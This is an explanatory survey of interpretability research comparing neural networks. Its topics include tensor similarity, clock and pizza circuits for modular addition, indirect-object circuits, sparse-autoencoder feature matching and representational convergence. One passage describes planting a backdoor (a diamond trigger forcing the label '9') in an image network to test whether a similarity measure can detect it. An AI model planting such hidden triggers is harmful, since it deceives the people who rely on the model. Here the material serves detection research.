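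### What the theory behind Congruity guarantees

Sun and Toneva offer two mathematical bounds to connect similar activations with similar algorithms. The first is roughly that if two networks have similar activations, their interpretations can't be far apart. But the bound also includes the spread of each interpretation's implementations, so it is informative only if that spread is small. They report that the larger networks in the permutation experiment had many parts that contribute nothing to the procedure. This makes the spread substantial, so the bound is weak for the experiment that best supports the measure.

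The second bound is supposed to show that different activations imply different interpretations. It has the form

distance between interpretations ≥ (distance between activations − allowances) / (sensitivity + 1).

The allowances cover the difference between the two networks' outputs and the errors of linear maps that predict each network's output from its activations and its activations from its output. But a lemma in the appendix proves that the distance between activations never exceeds these allowances, so the right-hand side of the bound is never above zero. Since every distance is at least zero, the bound rules nothing out. The case for inferring different algorithms from a low score therefore depends on the experiments.

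As in tests of causal abstraction, linear maps can miss a variable that one network stores as the size of a pattern, so Congruity could classify two networks as different even though they follow the same steps. Sun and Toneva chose linear maps because there is evidence that language models often represent features as directions, and such maps need few examples to fit. They note that one could first transform the activations in a more complicated way, though this would bring back the problem of maps that are too flexible.

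Sun and Toneva say that Congruity's grain depends entirely on which changes the experimenter makes to create the variants. If we allow only changes to components that do nothing, the variants stay close to the original, and small differences between two sorters will lower the score. If we also count a change of sorting method as harmless, the same two sorters may become indistinguishable. The experimenter does not have to name the algorithm but still has to decide which changes would preserve it.

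### Tensor similarity

Comparisons of activations or outputs depend on which inputs are tested. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) compares networks from their weights alone, which takes every possible input into account. The method requires networks in which each unit multiplies two weighted sums together, instead of applying a nonlinear function to one. The network's output is therefore a polynomial, a sum of terms such as 3x₁x₂, and its coefficients can be calculated from the weights. These coefficients form a tensor, a table of numbers that may have more than two dimensions.

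Tensor similarity is a cosine between two such tables:

similarity(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖).

Here ⟨A, B⟩ is the average product of the two networks' outputs over random inputs from a normal distribution, and ‖A‖ is the square root of ⟨A, A⟩. A formula gives this average directly from the weights, so no sampling is necessary. For example, if one network outputs x₁x₂ and another outputs x₁x₂ + x₁x₃, they share one of the second network's two equally important terms, and their similarity is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The similarity ranges from −1 to 1, and a similarity of 1 means that one network's output is always a fixed positive multiple of the other's.

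The measure doesn't depend on differences in the weights that have no effect on this function. The score stays the same if we reorder the units, double one weight and halve another to compensate, split one unit's work among several, or swap the order of a unit's two sums. For example, if one network multiplies x₁ by x₂ and another multiplies x₂ by x₁, a direct comparison of the corresponding weight matrices can give 0, but the networks' tensor similarity is 1. For networks with many layers, the calculation proceeds layer by layer, and the result is "a very tight approximation", according to an online summary of *When Are Two Networks the Same?*.

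Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues first tested the measure on networks for which they knew what had changed. In one experiment, a single-layer network learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around at 113. Its accuracy on new examples jumped from chance to perfect only after it had memorised the training examples, a delayed improvement known as grokking. They compared copies of the network saved during training and found that its function kept changing after the jump, which accuracy alone would not have shown. The function settled only near the end of training, along with the wave frequencies that the network used to represent numbers.

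In another experiment, they inserted a backdoor, a hidden rule that a particular trigger activates, into a network that had learned to read house numbers from photographs. They continued its training after adding a small black diamond to a tenth of the images and labelling those images "9". The network then answered "9" for 96 per cent of images with the diamond, while its accuracy on clean test images was still 81 per cent. For each measure, they calculated how much more similar the saved copies of the network were within each period, before or after the change, than between the two periods. A larger difference means the measure separates the periods more sharply.

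| What they compared | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weights, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, for the output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs works best if the researcher has the trigger, which whoever planted the backdoor keeps secret. Tensor similarity registers a change without the trigger. The result for the output "9" is less impressive than it looks, because a researcher wouldn't know in advance which output to examine, although the weights might help identify it, according to the online summary. The measure can also locate a difference without revealing what it is, according to the same summary. The researchers applied the measure to a small two-layer language model and found sharp changes during training that other measures blurred, but they didn't investigate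 what had changed.

The restriction to polynomial networks excludes nearly all of today's leading models. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence that such networks can perform about as well as ordinary ones, and argue that they are useful for testing ideas even if nobody adopts them at scale. A second limitation is that real inputs aren't drawn from a normal distribution. In a small test with nine kinds of input, the correlation between tensor similarity and the similarity of the networks' outputs was above 0.9 for eight kinds and 0.61 for the ninth. In the ninth, one of the four input numbers was always −10, so many of the weights had no effect on the network's outputs.

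A reader of the online summary objected that most possible inputs to a language model are meaningless strings, so most of the measured difference between two models might come from their behaviour on nonsense. The reply was that differences on random strings are worth detecting, and that the normal distribution can be replaced with statistics from a chosen dataset. Whether random strings should count depends on the purpose. Someone looking for a backdoor has good reason to include strange inputs, but these may distract someone asking whether two models parse English in the same way.

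### Equal functions and different steps

In their work on tensor similarity, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues define two networks as equivalent when their outputs are proportional on every input. Equivalent networks therefore have the same input-output behavior, apart from a difference in scale, but may use different algorithms. This is weaker than the claim that tensor similarity can verify that two networks "execute identical internal logic".

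There are at least two ways to multiply two numbers. One is to multiply them directly. The other uses the identity

x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²) / 4.

For 3 and 5, this means squaring 8 and 2 to get 64 and 4, subtracting to get 60, and dividing by 4 to get 15. A polynomial network can multiply x₁ by x₂ directly in one unit, or it can use two units, one for each square, and subtract and divide in the output layer. The two networks have identical coefficients, so their tensor similarity is exactly 1, although only the second computes the intermediate values 64 and 4. An experimenter who set the first square to zero would change the second network's answer from 15 to −1, but could make no matching change in the first network.

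A low score doesn't prove that two networks use different algorithms either. They might check permutations by the same steps but respond differently to inputs that aren't lists of whole numbers. Tensor similarity would count those differences even if no one ever gave the networks such inputs.

Applying the measure to parts of the networks comes closer to comparing their steps. The similarity between the unit that computes x₁x₂ and the one that computes (x₁ + x₂)² is only about 0.58, so the measure now distinguishes the two methods of multiplication. But we first have to choose which unit in one network to compare with which unit, or combination of units, in the other. If we compare the first network's unit with the second network's two units and the subtraction that follows them, the score is 1 again.

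## Whether separately trained networks learn the same circuits

According to the universality hypothesis, separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits. If so, a researcher who works out how one network does a task can expect to find the same circuit in other networks trained on it. To test this, researchers train many networks on one task until all of them succeed, then compare their internals. They have done this most thoroughly for modular addition, in which sums wrap around as hours do on a clock.

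### The clock procedure

Nanda and colleagues found that their transformer did modular addition by turning each number into an angle and adding the angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this the clock procedure in *The Clock and the Pizza*. For example, with the 12 numbers 0 to 11, 10 + 3 should give 1.

1. Place the numbers around a circle, 30 degrees apart, so that 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The network stores each number as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. 10 becomes (0.5, −0.87) and 3 becomes (0, 1).
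2. Add the angles by multiplying coordinates. The new cosine is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the new sine is −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the coordinates of the point at 30 degrees.
3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this point. The answer 1 is at 30 degrees, so it scores 1. Its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and the rest score less.

The second step multiplies coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other. An attention head can do this because it multiplies the information at a position by a weight that depends on the input.

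### The pizza procedure

Zhong and colleagues also trained transformers with constant attention, in which the attention weights are the same for every input, so the attention layer can only add the two numbers' coordinates. These networks learned modular addition well, but they computed it by a different method.

1. Place the numbers around the circle as before.
2. Find the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3 it is (0.25, 0.07), which lies at an angle of 15 degrees, 0.26 of the way from the centre to the edge.
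3. Double the angle. This gives 30 degrees, the position of the answer 1.
4. Score each answer as the clock does, but multiply the score by the midpoint's distance from the centre. The answer 1 now scores 0.26, and its neighbours score 0.22.

The sum 7 + 6 also gives 1. Its midpoint is at 195 degrees, directly across the circle from 15, and doubling 195 gives 390, which is the same angle as 30. The midpoints for all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, and the region around that line forms two opposite pizza slices.

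A network can approximately double an angle without multiplication by using absolute values, which are easy to build from units that output zero below some point. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. At 15 degrees, the first expression is 0.71 and the second is 0.87. Real networks combine more terms. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by listing the layer's outputs for every input, which does not show how the layer does it.

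The pizza procedure has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a circle of 12 numbers, the midpoints for 9 + 3 and 8 + 2 both fall at the centre, although the answers are 0 and 10. The experiments used 59 numbers, so no two were exactly opposite, but some pairs came close and gave a very weak signal.

The networks compensated for this by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. On a circle where consecutive numbers are one place apart, two numbers that differ by 29 are almost opposite, and their midpoint is only 0.03 from the centre. On a circle where consecutive numbers are 17 places apart, the same two numbers are 21 places apart, and their midpoint is 0.44 from the centre. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, a pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, compared with 91.4 per cent with three circles.

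### What decides which procedure a network learns

To find out when each procedure appears, Zhong and colleagues introduced a setting called the attention rate. At 0 the attention is constant, at 1 it is the usual trainable kind, and values in between mix the two. They trained many one-layer transformers with random attention rates and classified the ones that reached perfect accuracy on new sums.

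One of the two measures was how similarly a score responds to small changes in the first number's coordinates and in the second's. A pizza uses only the sum of the coordinates, so the two responses should be identical, while a clock's generally differ. The similarity was 99 per cent in a typical network with constant attention and 33 per cent in one with trainable attention. The other measure was how much the correct answer's score depends on the distance between the two numbers, as it does in a pizza.

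Networks learned the Pizza algorithm at low attention rates and the Clock algorithm at high ones, with a fairly sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn the Clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this is because widening a network increases the capacity of its other layers more than that of attention.

Some networks fell between the two types, and Zhong and colleagues think these may run a clock on some circles and a pizza on others. A short list of procedures may not cover every network, since only 34 per cent of the successful one-layer transformers met the paper's standard for storing numbers on circles. Among transformers with two to four layers, about one in ten did. In others the numbers lay along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the detailed analysis of these for later.

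### The argument for one abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention all follow one algorithm. The algorithm they propose is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, a result in number theory that lets us replace one large modular sum with several small ones.

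The sum 10 + 3 modulo 12 is again a useful example. When divided by 3, the two numbers leave remainders 1 and 0, so the answer must leave remainder 1, which means it is 1, 4, 7 or 10. When divided by 4, they leave remainders 2 and 3. These add up to 5, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, so the answer must be 1, 5 or 9. The answer is therefore 1, the only number on both lists.

This doesn't work for 59 numbers, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks do something similar with approximate groups. Each hidden unit responds to answers close together on one of the network's circles. A single unit gives only a rough clue, but every circle supports the right answer, while only some support each wrong one.

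A network needs few circles, even when it handles many numbers. McCracken and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealised network that adds up one cosine score from each of its randomly chosen circles. By their formula, five circles are enough for 59 numbers to give a 90 per cent chance that the right answer leads every other by at least a tenth of the highest possible score. For 590 numbers, seven are enough. In trained networks, the number of circles also grew roughly with the logarithm of how many numbers there were.

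They also replaced the signals reaching hidden units with simple fitted waves, and the networks usually stayed accurate across many designs and training settings. This is better evidence than a resemblance between activations, because it shows that the networks work without whatever the waves leave out. When there were 66 numbers, which can be divided into exact groups, networks of every design tended to use the circles that correspond to those groups.

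Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable coordinates for the numbers fit less well. They learned every possible circle, which would be 29 for 59 numbers, rather than a handful. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a layer or making the coordinates trainable removes the difference, but they don't know why.

McCracken and colleagues hope to extend the algorithm to other tasks with the same kind of mathematical structure, such as combining two reorderings of a list. Researchers have also disagreed about how networks do that task. According to McCracken and colleagues, Chughtai and colleagues thought that networks used a generalised version of the clock, but Stander and colleagues examined networks trained under identical conditions and found that they used exact groups. McCracken and colleagues treat exact groups as a special case of approximate ones. They have not examined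 the many tasks whose mathematical complexity falls between that of modular addition and that of combining reorderings.

### Where the two accounts disagree

McCracken and colleagues define an abstract algorithm as a template that can be implemented in different ways. For example, two programs can both search a road network by visiting every neighbouring town first, even if they store their lists of towns differently. On this definition, clocks and pizzas can be different circuits for the same algorithm. Zhong and colleagues could accept this, because the two papers describe the networks at different levels of detail.

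Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that ordinary training produces clocks. They looked at the signals that reach the hidden units after attention. These signals would form a circle, with one point for each answer, if the network had already added the angles, and a filled disc if it had only averaged the coordinates. In both a clock and a pizza that Zhong and colleagues had trained, the signals formed nearly the same disc.

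Researchers compared which pairs of numbers the hidden units responded to most strongly across hundreds of networks. On this measure, networks with constant attention differed from those with trainable attention by 0.024. The two differed from a still simpler network, which adds the coordinates without any attention, by 0.097 and 0.124. All three differences were statistically reliable, so the networks aren't identical even by this standard.

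Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues contradict the earlier account on the factual question of whether a network adds the angles before its hidden layer. But their finding doesn't rule out the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured elsewhere in the networks.

| Property | Constant attention ("pizza") | Trainable attention ("clock") |
|---|---|---|
| Combines several circles | yes | yes |
| Shape of the signals reaching the hidden units | disc | disc |
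| Similarity of responses to the two numbers | 99% | 33% |
| Accuracy with only three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

Someone can treat both columns as one kind to predict how many circles a network will need for 590 numbers, but they have to separate the columns to predict which sums it will get wrong after losing some of its circles.

The idealised procedures differ in the same way. Because 10 + 3 and 7 + 6 have the same answer, the clock is in exactly the same state after adding the angles for either sum, so swapping one state for the other changes nothing. The pizza has a different midpoint for each sum. If we replace its midpoint for 7 + 6 with the one for 10 + 3, it still outputs 1, but the lead over the neighbouring answers falls from 0.13 to 0.03.

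If a network receives the two numbers' coordinates side by side instead of added together, its hidden units keep the two positions separate, and their signals form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Adding the coordinates flattens the torus into the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues group the networks more coarsely and count them all as using one family of shapes. But flattening loses information, because it puts the pairs 9 + 3 and 8 + 2 on the same point of the disc when they are on different points of the torus. The two designs will therefore have trouble with different sums.

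*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers another description, in which the output is a majority vote among the hidden units. Each unit's vote is a signal that peaks at the right answer, plus some noise, and the majority is right because the units share that signal. The strength of a unit's vote depends on the distance between the two numbers being added, much as in the pizza algorithm. This account describes how the units' contributions combine, so it is compatible with the algorithm that McCracken and colleagues propose.

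### Other kinds of arithmetic

Two networks can also look different because researchers described them in unsuitable coordinates. Earlier work found that networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use every possible circle, unlike networks trained on addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that this difference comes from the order in which researchers listed the numbers.

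For example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 modulo 7, meaning that we keep only the remainder after dividing by 7. So 2 is 3² (9 leaves a remainder of 2) and 4 is 3⁴ (81 leaves a remainder of 4). To multiply 2 by 4, we can add the exponents to get 3⁶, which is 1, the same remainder that 8 leaves. Multiplication becomes addition once we list the numbers by exponent. A study that compared the two networks with the numbers in their usual order would report different algorithms, although on Nguyen's account both networks use the same one.

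Similar features have been found in networks built for different purposes. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image generator to do modular addition with pictures of numbers, and found repeating wave patterns that the network combined by the same rules of trigonometry.

Large language models also store numbers partly as waves, and several studies have identified circuits that these models use for addition, according to *Convergent Evolution* (2026). The waves are slightly surprising because ordinary addition doesn't wrap around. One reason for them may be how models divide text into tokens, the pieces they read and write. If a token holds up to three digits, a model adding 700 and 500 has to write 200 as its last token, which is the sum wrapped around at 1,000. *Convergent Evolution* found that in models trained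 on addition from scratch, the way the models divided numbers into tokens determined whether the waves appeared.

The waves therefore come partly from how the task is encoded as tokens, and two models with the same tokens may share them for that reason. Models that share the waves may also combine them differently. The clock and pizza algorithms, for example, both start by representing numbers as points on circles but use different computations from there.

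### Circuits for indirect objects in GPT-2 and Pythia

For language, the most useful comparisons come from indirect-object identification, the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". The published circuit for GPT-2 small includes name-mover heads, which copy a name to the output, and S-inhibition heads, which make the name-movers less likely to copy the repeated name.

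Sun and Toneva report that Merullo and colleagues (2024) found the same circuit in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. Tigges and colleagues (2024) found a different circuit in Pythia models, which was consistent across all the sizes they examined. The larger Pythia models used more components, but Tigges and colleagues interpreted the circuit the same way at each size.

Model size made little difference to the algorithm within each family. The differences in circuits between families are harder to explain because the families also differ in design and training text.

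A cleaner comparison keeps the architecture and training text fixed and changes only the random seed. He and colleagues did this with five models that have the same architecture as GPT-2 small. Another research group had trained all five on the same text with the same recipe, changing only the seed. He and colleagues compared these models with each other and with the original GPT-2 small, which OpenAI had trained separately.

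### Circuit size

He and colleagues compared the models by circuit size. They took two sentences that differed only in which name was repeated, so that the correct answer was "Mary" for one and "John" for the other. They ran the model on the first sentence, but replaced the outputs of some attention heads at the last word with the same heads' outputs on the second. The interchange succeeded if the model then ranked the second sentence's answer above the first's. Circuit size is the number of heads in the smallest set whose interchange succeeds in more than a chosen share of cases, such as 90 per cent.

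For each model, they picked the 14 heads with the most influence on the answer and tested all 16,384 subsets of those heads on 2,048 pairs of sentences. To make sure they hadn't missed a smaller circuit elsewhere, they also tested each of the model's 144 heads alone and every pair of them. All six models chose the right name at least 98.9 per cent of the time.

| Model | Success with best single head | Best pair | Best three | Size at 90% | Size at 95% |
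|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

At the 90 per cent threshold, the five models that differ only in their seed all have a circuit size of two, and GPT-2 small has three. The five differ from one another only at the stricter threshold. The difference from GPT-2 small is much larger than any difference between seeds, so it may come from how the models were trained.

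GPT-2 small's three heads are all S-inhibition heads from the published circuit, in layers 7 and 8. Every seed model has one head in layer 8 and one in a later layer, layer 10 in four models and layer 9 in the other. The seed models therefore also resemble one another more than they resemble GPT-2 small in the location of their heads, although He and colleagues didn't work out what each of those heads does.

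Unlike some very small networks, these models do not contain many equally good circuits. In each seed model, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passed the 90 per cent threshold. In GPT-2 small, only one set of three among the 14 heads tested passed.

### Whether a different size means a different algorithm

Some differences in circuit size come only from the choice of threshold. Raising it from 90 to 91 per cent would increase the circuit from three heads to four in GPT-2 small, and from two to three in the models with seeds 49 and 343. Small fluctuations during training can also change the size. In the model with seed 21, the success of the best pair of heads went from 95.8 per cent to about 94 and back to 96.3 over the second half of training, so at the 95 per cent threshold the circuit went from two heads to three and back to two. The model's accuracy stayed between 98.5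 and 99.2 per cent throughout, and nothing suggests that its algorithm changed and then changed back.

The difference between GPT-2 small and the seed models is more robust, since GPT-2 small needs three heads and every seed model needs fewer at any threshold from 47 to 90 per cent. Their circuits are organised differently, but even a robust difference in size can be only a matter of implementation.

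All 30 recurrent networks that reported whether a sequence contained an odd number of 1s were perfectly accurate, but their circuit sizes ranged from two to four. An obvious algorithm for this task stores "odd" or "even" and switches the value at every 1. One network could store the value in a single unit, while another could store copies in three units and go by the majority. Replacing one unit would change the first network's answer, but changing the second's would require replacing two. Their circuit sizes would therefore be one and two, even though both store the same value and update it by the same rule.

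Two circuits of the same size can also run different algorithms. In the sentence about Mary and John, one model might record that the repeated name is "John", while another records that it is the second of the two names. Each could store this in two heads. Both would pass the test from He and colleagues, because switching the repeated name from John to Mary changes both the name and its place in the order.

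A different pair of sentences would distinguish the model that records the repeated name from the model that records its place. The second sentence would begin "When John and Mary went to the store" and still repeat John, who now comes first. If we move the record from this sentence into the original one, the model that records the name still avoids John and answers "Mary", but the model that records the place avoids the first name in the original sentence, which is Mary, and answers "John".

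So circuit size is better at showing that two networks differ in structure than at showing whether they share an algorithm.

### Larger language models

He and colleagues extended the measurement to seven models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters, from three families (Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Granite). These models have hundreds of heads, so the researchers could not test every set of heads. They searched for small sets that worked and, where they could, confirmed statistically that no smaller set did. For many models this gives only a range for the circuit size.

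For indirect objects, all seven ranges at the 90 per cent threshold include three. The smallest model has the narrowest range, exactly three, and the largest has the widest, two to seven. The measurements are therefore consistent with every model having the same circuit size, but they don't establish it. The same is true of the four models tested on a multiple-choice task, in which a sentence states an object's colour and the model must pick the letter beside that colour.

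The ranges rule out a common circuit size on only one of the three tasks, recalling a country's capital. Three Qwen2.5 models recalled capitals with at least 99.9 per cent accuracy, and He and colleagues could determine the sizes of their circuits exactly.

| Model | Size at 50% | Size at 90% | Size at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 1 | 2 | 2 |
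| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The middle model needs one fewer head at all three thresholds, so the difference doesn't depend on which one is used. It also doesn't follow the trend that Tigges and colleagues saw in Pythia, where larger models used more components. The two results don't conflict, because Tigges and colleagues counted all the components of a circuit for a different task, while He and colleagues counted only the fewest heads that can carry the answer across.

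The interchange replaces heads only at the last word of the prompt and leaves the model's computation at earlier words unchanged, which limits what the difference in recall can mean. In "The capital of France is", a model may already have retrieved "Paris" while processing "France", in which case the heads at the last word only have to move it there. The three Qwen2.5 models could then retrieve the capital in the same way and differ only in how many heads move it.

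## Whether features and circuits are kinds in the causal sense

The universality hypothesis, which Olah and colleagues put forward in 2020, is a claim about classification. Someone who says that two image-recognition networks both have a curve detector puts a part of each in the same category. They usually also expect what they learn about one curve detector to be true of the other, as philosophers expect of members of a kind. We can therefore ask of curve detectors, as Khalidi asks of gold and episodic memory, whether they share further properties and whether the same type of causal process produces those properties.

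Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, distinguish a strong hypothesis, that all good models learn the same representations, from a weaker version, that models trained on the same data share features even if they differ in size. They doubt that every feature appears in every good model and claim support only for the weaker version.

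### Matching features across networks

Early on, researchers looked for shared features by running two networks on the same inputs and finding pairs of units, one from each network, that were active on the same inputs. But a single unit often responds to several unrelated properties. As Williams and colleagues explain, this led researchers to suspect that networks represent more features than they have units by giving each feature its own direction in the activations.

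Researchers often find these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of learned directions. Each direction has a coefficient that is zero for most inputs. Researchers call the list of directions a dictionary and take each entry to stand for a feature. One entry might be active only on the last comma in a list, and another only on words for food.

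Researchers can train a dictionary for each network and then match the entries. *Towards Universality* (2024) did this for two language models with different architectures, Pythia and Mamba, using dictionaries of 24,576 entries for each layer. It matched each Pythia entry to the Mamba entry whose activity correlated most highly with its own over a million tokens of text. The search runs in one direction, so several Pythia entries can match the same Mamba entry.

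The alternative is to train one dictionary for several models at once. Crosscoders do this, and researchers mostly use them to compare a model with a fine-tuned version of itself. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared dictionary for four language models of about a billion parameters each, all from different families. Each model has its own encoder, which turns its activations into coefficients for the shared entries, and its own decoder, which turns the coefficients back into activations. In about half of the training steps, a vote across the models selects the entries for a stretch of text. In the rest, one randomly chosen model determines the selection for all of them, so that each learns to use the dictionary without the others. Each model's coefficients also have to reconstruct the other models' activations.

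When each model used the shared dictionary alone, the dictionary captured an average of 80.3 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 83.1 per cent for dictionaries trained separately for each model. A crosscoder captured 57.4 per cent, largely because it did badly on one of the four models. The activity of the shared entries was 1.8 times as strongly correlated across models as that of entries matched after separate training.

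These results show that a single dictionary can describe four models well. They are weaker evidence that the models already had the same parts, because the training rewards the models for using the same entries. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge this about two of their three tests of whether the dictionary is really shared.

### Two dictionaries for one network

Two dictionaries can differ even if they describe the same network. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five dictionaries for one layer of a vision network, changing only the random seed. Li paired the entries of one dictionary with those of another so that their directions agreed as closely as possible overall. The test of each pair was as follows:

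1. Subtract the first entry's contribution from the layer, let the later layers run, and record the change in the network's output.
2. Do the same with its partner from the other dictionary.
3. Pass the pair if the squared difference between the two changes is at most a quarter of the squared size of the first.

For example, a second change in the same direction as the first but half as large would just pass.

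Li repeated this in three settings that differed in the network, the layer or the number of entries, with 2,560 pairs in each. Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, depending on the setting. No pairs passed when the second dictionary had random directions. None passed either when Li kept all the directions of a dictionary but shuffled the rules that determine which inputs activate each entry, so identical directions aren't enough for a pair to pass.

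Both dictionaries described the same network, so the failures must come from the dictionaries. For example, one dictionary may split a feature into several entries that the other treats as one, and one-to-one matching can't pair one entry with several. When an entry in one network's dictionary has no counterpart in another network's, researchers therefore can't conclude that the networks differ, because a second dictionary for the first network might have lacked a counterpart too.

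### Convergence between better models

A broader version of universality concerns whole representations. Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis (2024) is that networks' representations become more alike as the networks improve, even if one learns from images and another from text, because they converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Part of their evidence came from 1,024 captioned images. For each one, they found the ten nearest images in a vision model's activations and the ten nearest captions in a language model's, then counted the items that appeared in both lists. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models.

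*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but says researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to. Attempts to check the evidence have produced less favourable results.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* compared the models' scores with their scores when images and captions were paired at random. Larger models tend to score higher even on random pairs, partly because researchers report the best match between any two layers, and deeper models have more layers to choose from. Before the paper corrected for this, language models' ability correlated at 0.86 with their similarity to vision models as measured by CKA, which compares the overall geometry of activations. After the correction, the correlation was 0.45. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours instead, the correlation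 stayed near 0.85, so the paper concludes that models converge on which items are close together but not on how far apart they are.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with more items. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5 per cent of their ten nearest neighbours with 1,024 items, but 0.8 per cent with 15 million. The greater difficulty of matching in a larger collection doesn't fully explain the drop, since pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still shared between 35 and 62 per cent in the larger collections. In a small collection, both kinds of model may place a picture of a car near the only other car. In a large one, the vision model may place it nearest a car in the same pose, while the language model places it nearest a caption about the same make.

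When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest one per cent of items instead of the nearest ten items, the overlap stayed about the same however large the collection was. They conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but organise the details differently. They also found that recent language models with higher scores on reasoning tests are no longer more similar to vision models, though the trend partly continues on older benchmarks of language understanding.

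Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the studies seem to conflict because some use stricter tests than others. Suppose three items are at distances 1, 2 and 3 from a fourth in one model, and at distances 1, 4 and 9 in another. The models agree on which item is nearest but not on the ratios between the distances, so they could pass a test of shared neighbours and fail a test of shared geometry.

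Shi and colleagues also regard global convergence as an open question, for two reasons. First, when the collection grows but the number of neighbours stays at ten, the models are compared at shorter distances, which explains at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found. Second, the correction for chance can remove a trend when applied to the best score over all pairs of layers. At a fixed layer, the corrected CKA scores of language models still trended in the original direction.

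They are more sceptical of *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), which separates which items are related from how far apart they are. Its evidence for a shared global structure comes from a tree that connects all the items with the shortest total length. In the vision and language models that Shi and colleagues tested, about 88 per cent of the links that two trees shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the evidence from neighbours.

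Koepke and colleagues could accept the point about distances, because they too describe the test as becoming finer as the collection grows. They hold that two models have the same representation only if they agree at fine levels of detail as well as coarse ones. The remaining dispute is largely about how detailed the agreement must be. From a caption's nearest neighbours in the language model, we can predict roughly what sort of picture will be near its image in the vision model, but not which pictures.

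*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models were more alike (CKA score 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). It concludes that the similarity left after training comes from shared architecture and shared patterns in the data. The two scores alone don't establish this, since training could remove one similarity and create another. The paper also found almost no similarity at the models' input layers and attributed the similarity in middle layers to learned transformations. A more serious problem for the Platonic hypothesis is the paper's finding that the models were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

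Two networks could have complete agreement about neighbours and still use their representations differently. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the hypothesis lacks a criterion for what a representation is about, so we might mistake a spurious correlation for a shared representation. The paper suggests improving the hypothesis by considering which tasks networks use their representations for.

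### Five differences from causal accounts of kinds

Khalidi and Boyle classify whole capacities, such as episodic memory and empathy. Interpretability researchers usually classify the parts that produce a capacity, such as a direction in the activations or a circuit. Two networks can have the same kind of part but different kinds of mechanism, as the clock and pizza procedures show. A causal theory can still apply to parts because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a component of one mechanism is often itself a mechanism with smaller parts.

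The two approaches also differ on what makes two members the same. Feature matching usually relies on what activates an entry. For Khalidi, the members of a kind must also have similar effects, and for the same reasons. Li's test comes closer because it compares the effects of removing each entry. But we still have to decide which effects should be similar. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that a feature may support one operation, such as copying, while the context supplies what to copy. Such a feature might make "Paris" more likely in one sentence and "Rome" in another. Whether those count as the same effect depends on whether we compare the words or the operation.

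Researchers usually judge a dictionary by how well it reconstructs activations, but its entries must support predictions to count as kinds. Li's results show how much these two standards can differ. In one setting, all five dictionaries left between 10.4 and 10.5 per cent of the variance unexplained, so the reconstruction scores gave no reason to prefer one over another. Yet at most 70 per cent of matched entries had similar effects in any setting. In the setting with the near-identical scores, even dictionaries with random directions explained 81.5 per cent of the variance, although none of their entries passed as a counterpart of a learned one.

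Reconstruction scores can be misleading for new models too. Ognev and colleagues added a model from another laboratory, released after they had trained the shared dictionary, and kept the existing entries fixed. The dictionary reconstructed the new model's activations about as well as a dictionary trained for that model alone. But they had trained a new encoder to choose the entries that the original models chose, so the result shows that the new model can be fitted to the existing entries, not whether those entries have the same effects in it.

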